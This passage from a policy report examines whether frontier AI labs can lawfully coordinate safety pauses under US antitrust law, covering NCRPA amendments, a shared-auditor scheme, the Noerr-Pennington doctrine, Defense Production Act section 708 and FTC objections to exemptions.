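Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, supports new guidance and an exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity Act. He would also amend the NCRPA to cover joint pauses in development if the labs could show that a pause reduced a specific risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

The proposal draws on a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Labs would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other labs, which would pause work on similar models. The labs would investigate the danger, add safeguards and resume work once they met agreed safety thresholds.

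If each lab decided for itself whether to pause, none could rely on the others to stop, but a contract among the labs might be illegal per se. Each lab could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when one lab's model failed a test. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers this more defensible than a contract among the labs. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, so a plaintiff could argue that the auditor was the hub of an agreement among rivals.

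He also notes that a pause is more effective if labs commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and penalise those that cheat. Each of these steps would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement, and better drafting cannot remove this difficulty.

Amending the NCRPA would reduce this legal risk without eliminating it. Labs that filed a suitable notice would avoid treble damages, and a court would have to apply the rule of reason, but they could still lose because of the engineers' case. To make such pauses reliably lawful, Congress would have to tell courts to count reduced risk as a benefit.

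Members could also abuse the choice of trigger. Suppose Alder is strong in biology and Birch in coding. If Alder persuaded the group to pause models that scored well on a hacking test, the pause would mostly hurt Birch. An outside body could reduce this problem by choosing the tests before anyone knew which models would trigger a pause.

### Safety talks without an exemption

Hanley and Rao want to structure AI safety talks within existing law, without an antitrust exemption, until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Miller says the existing routes to joint safety work differ in how much protection and oversight they provide.

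The Noerr-Pennington doctrine gives companies the most freedom when they discuss what the government should do. To prepare a joint request for a law requiring a 60-day test period, for example, a consortium would need an agenda limited to the proposed law and a rule against revealing members' own launch plans. The Frontier Model Forum would also have to drop its policy against lobbying or leave this work to another body.

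The main danger is that members would use discussion of a law as cover for an agreement. If one lab said it could accept 60 days and another replied that it would start next month, they would be discussing their own plans as well as the law. Independent observers and detailed minutes would make this harder to hide.

### Talks convened by the White House

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

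The accord does not appear to give these companies any antitrust protection. A president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing voluntary commitments with companies, and official encouragement did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

The present commitments need little protection from antitrust law, because a company can hire an auditor without consulting its rivals. The antitrust risk would grow if the companies used the work on minimum standards to negotiate a common limit on releases. Officials could also create risk by telling each lab when the others planned to launch, because the government would then be passing competitively sensitive information between rivals.

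Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Felstead suggests for further study, provides a safer procedure. It lets the president work with companies on voluntary agreements that support national defence, and it gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government normally has to announce the meetings where companies develop an agreement, let interested outsiders attend and keep a full transcript, though it can close a meeting to protect national security. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose.

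During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to set up an agreement that let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate. It held a public meeting in May 2020, and the agreement took effect that August. A similar agreement on AI could cover almost any subject with a convincing link to national defence, including release dates. But three months is too long to wait to share an urgent warning, so the government would need to have the agreement in place before an emergency.

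The White House does not appear to have used this procedure for the accord. If it did, it would need to guard against favouritism. Officials might invite the largest labs and adopt safety rules that suited them, and smaller developers might learn the details only after the meetings. Public transcripts would help those developers object, but the government would probably close the most important discussions to the public.

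### The case against an exemption

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objects mainly to companies that want both an antitrust exemption and new regulation. Speaking personally at a Georgetown University event on September 15, he said such companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026).

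If three leading labs agreed to wait 90 days, a newcomer could take their customers, and the three labs would still have to compete with one another if regulation only kept newcomers out. Together, the agreement and the regulation could let the leading labs slow down without losing many customers to competitors.

This is a strong objection to Dario Amodei's position, because he has asked for both a waiver and legislation on the pace of development. It is a much weaker objection to an exemption for sharing jailbreaks, which would not stop anyone from releasing a better model.

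The administration has also dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360, a term implying that the companies want to keep competitors out. But it has promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, which suggests that it does not oppose all joint work. The Office of Sen. Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) calls the bill's protection "targeted", but the bill's section on joint delays would permit much of what the administration appears to oppose.

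Most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. The Chamber did not name them or publish a count. One argued that new technology could quickly make a statute obsolete and that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. The Schiff-Banks bill is open to this criticism because it has no expiry date. Another specialist wanted the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but doubted that today's antitrust agencies would review it well.

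The specialists were answering a question about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities, the area where guidance protects labs least from private lawsuits. One of them preferred to regulate AI before it causes harm. This would avoid the antitrust problem, because labs that each obey a law requiring a delay have not conspired. But it would again raise Ferguson's concern about barriers to entry, so lawmakers would have to write safety requirements that a capable newcomer could afford to meet.
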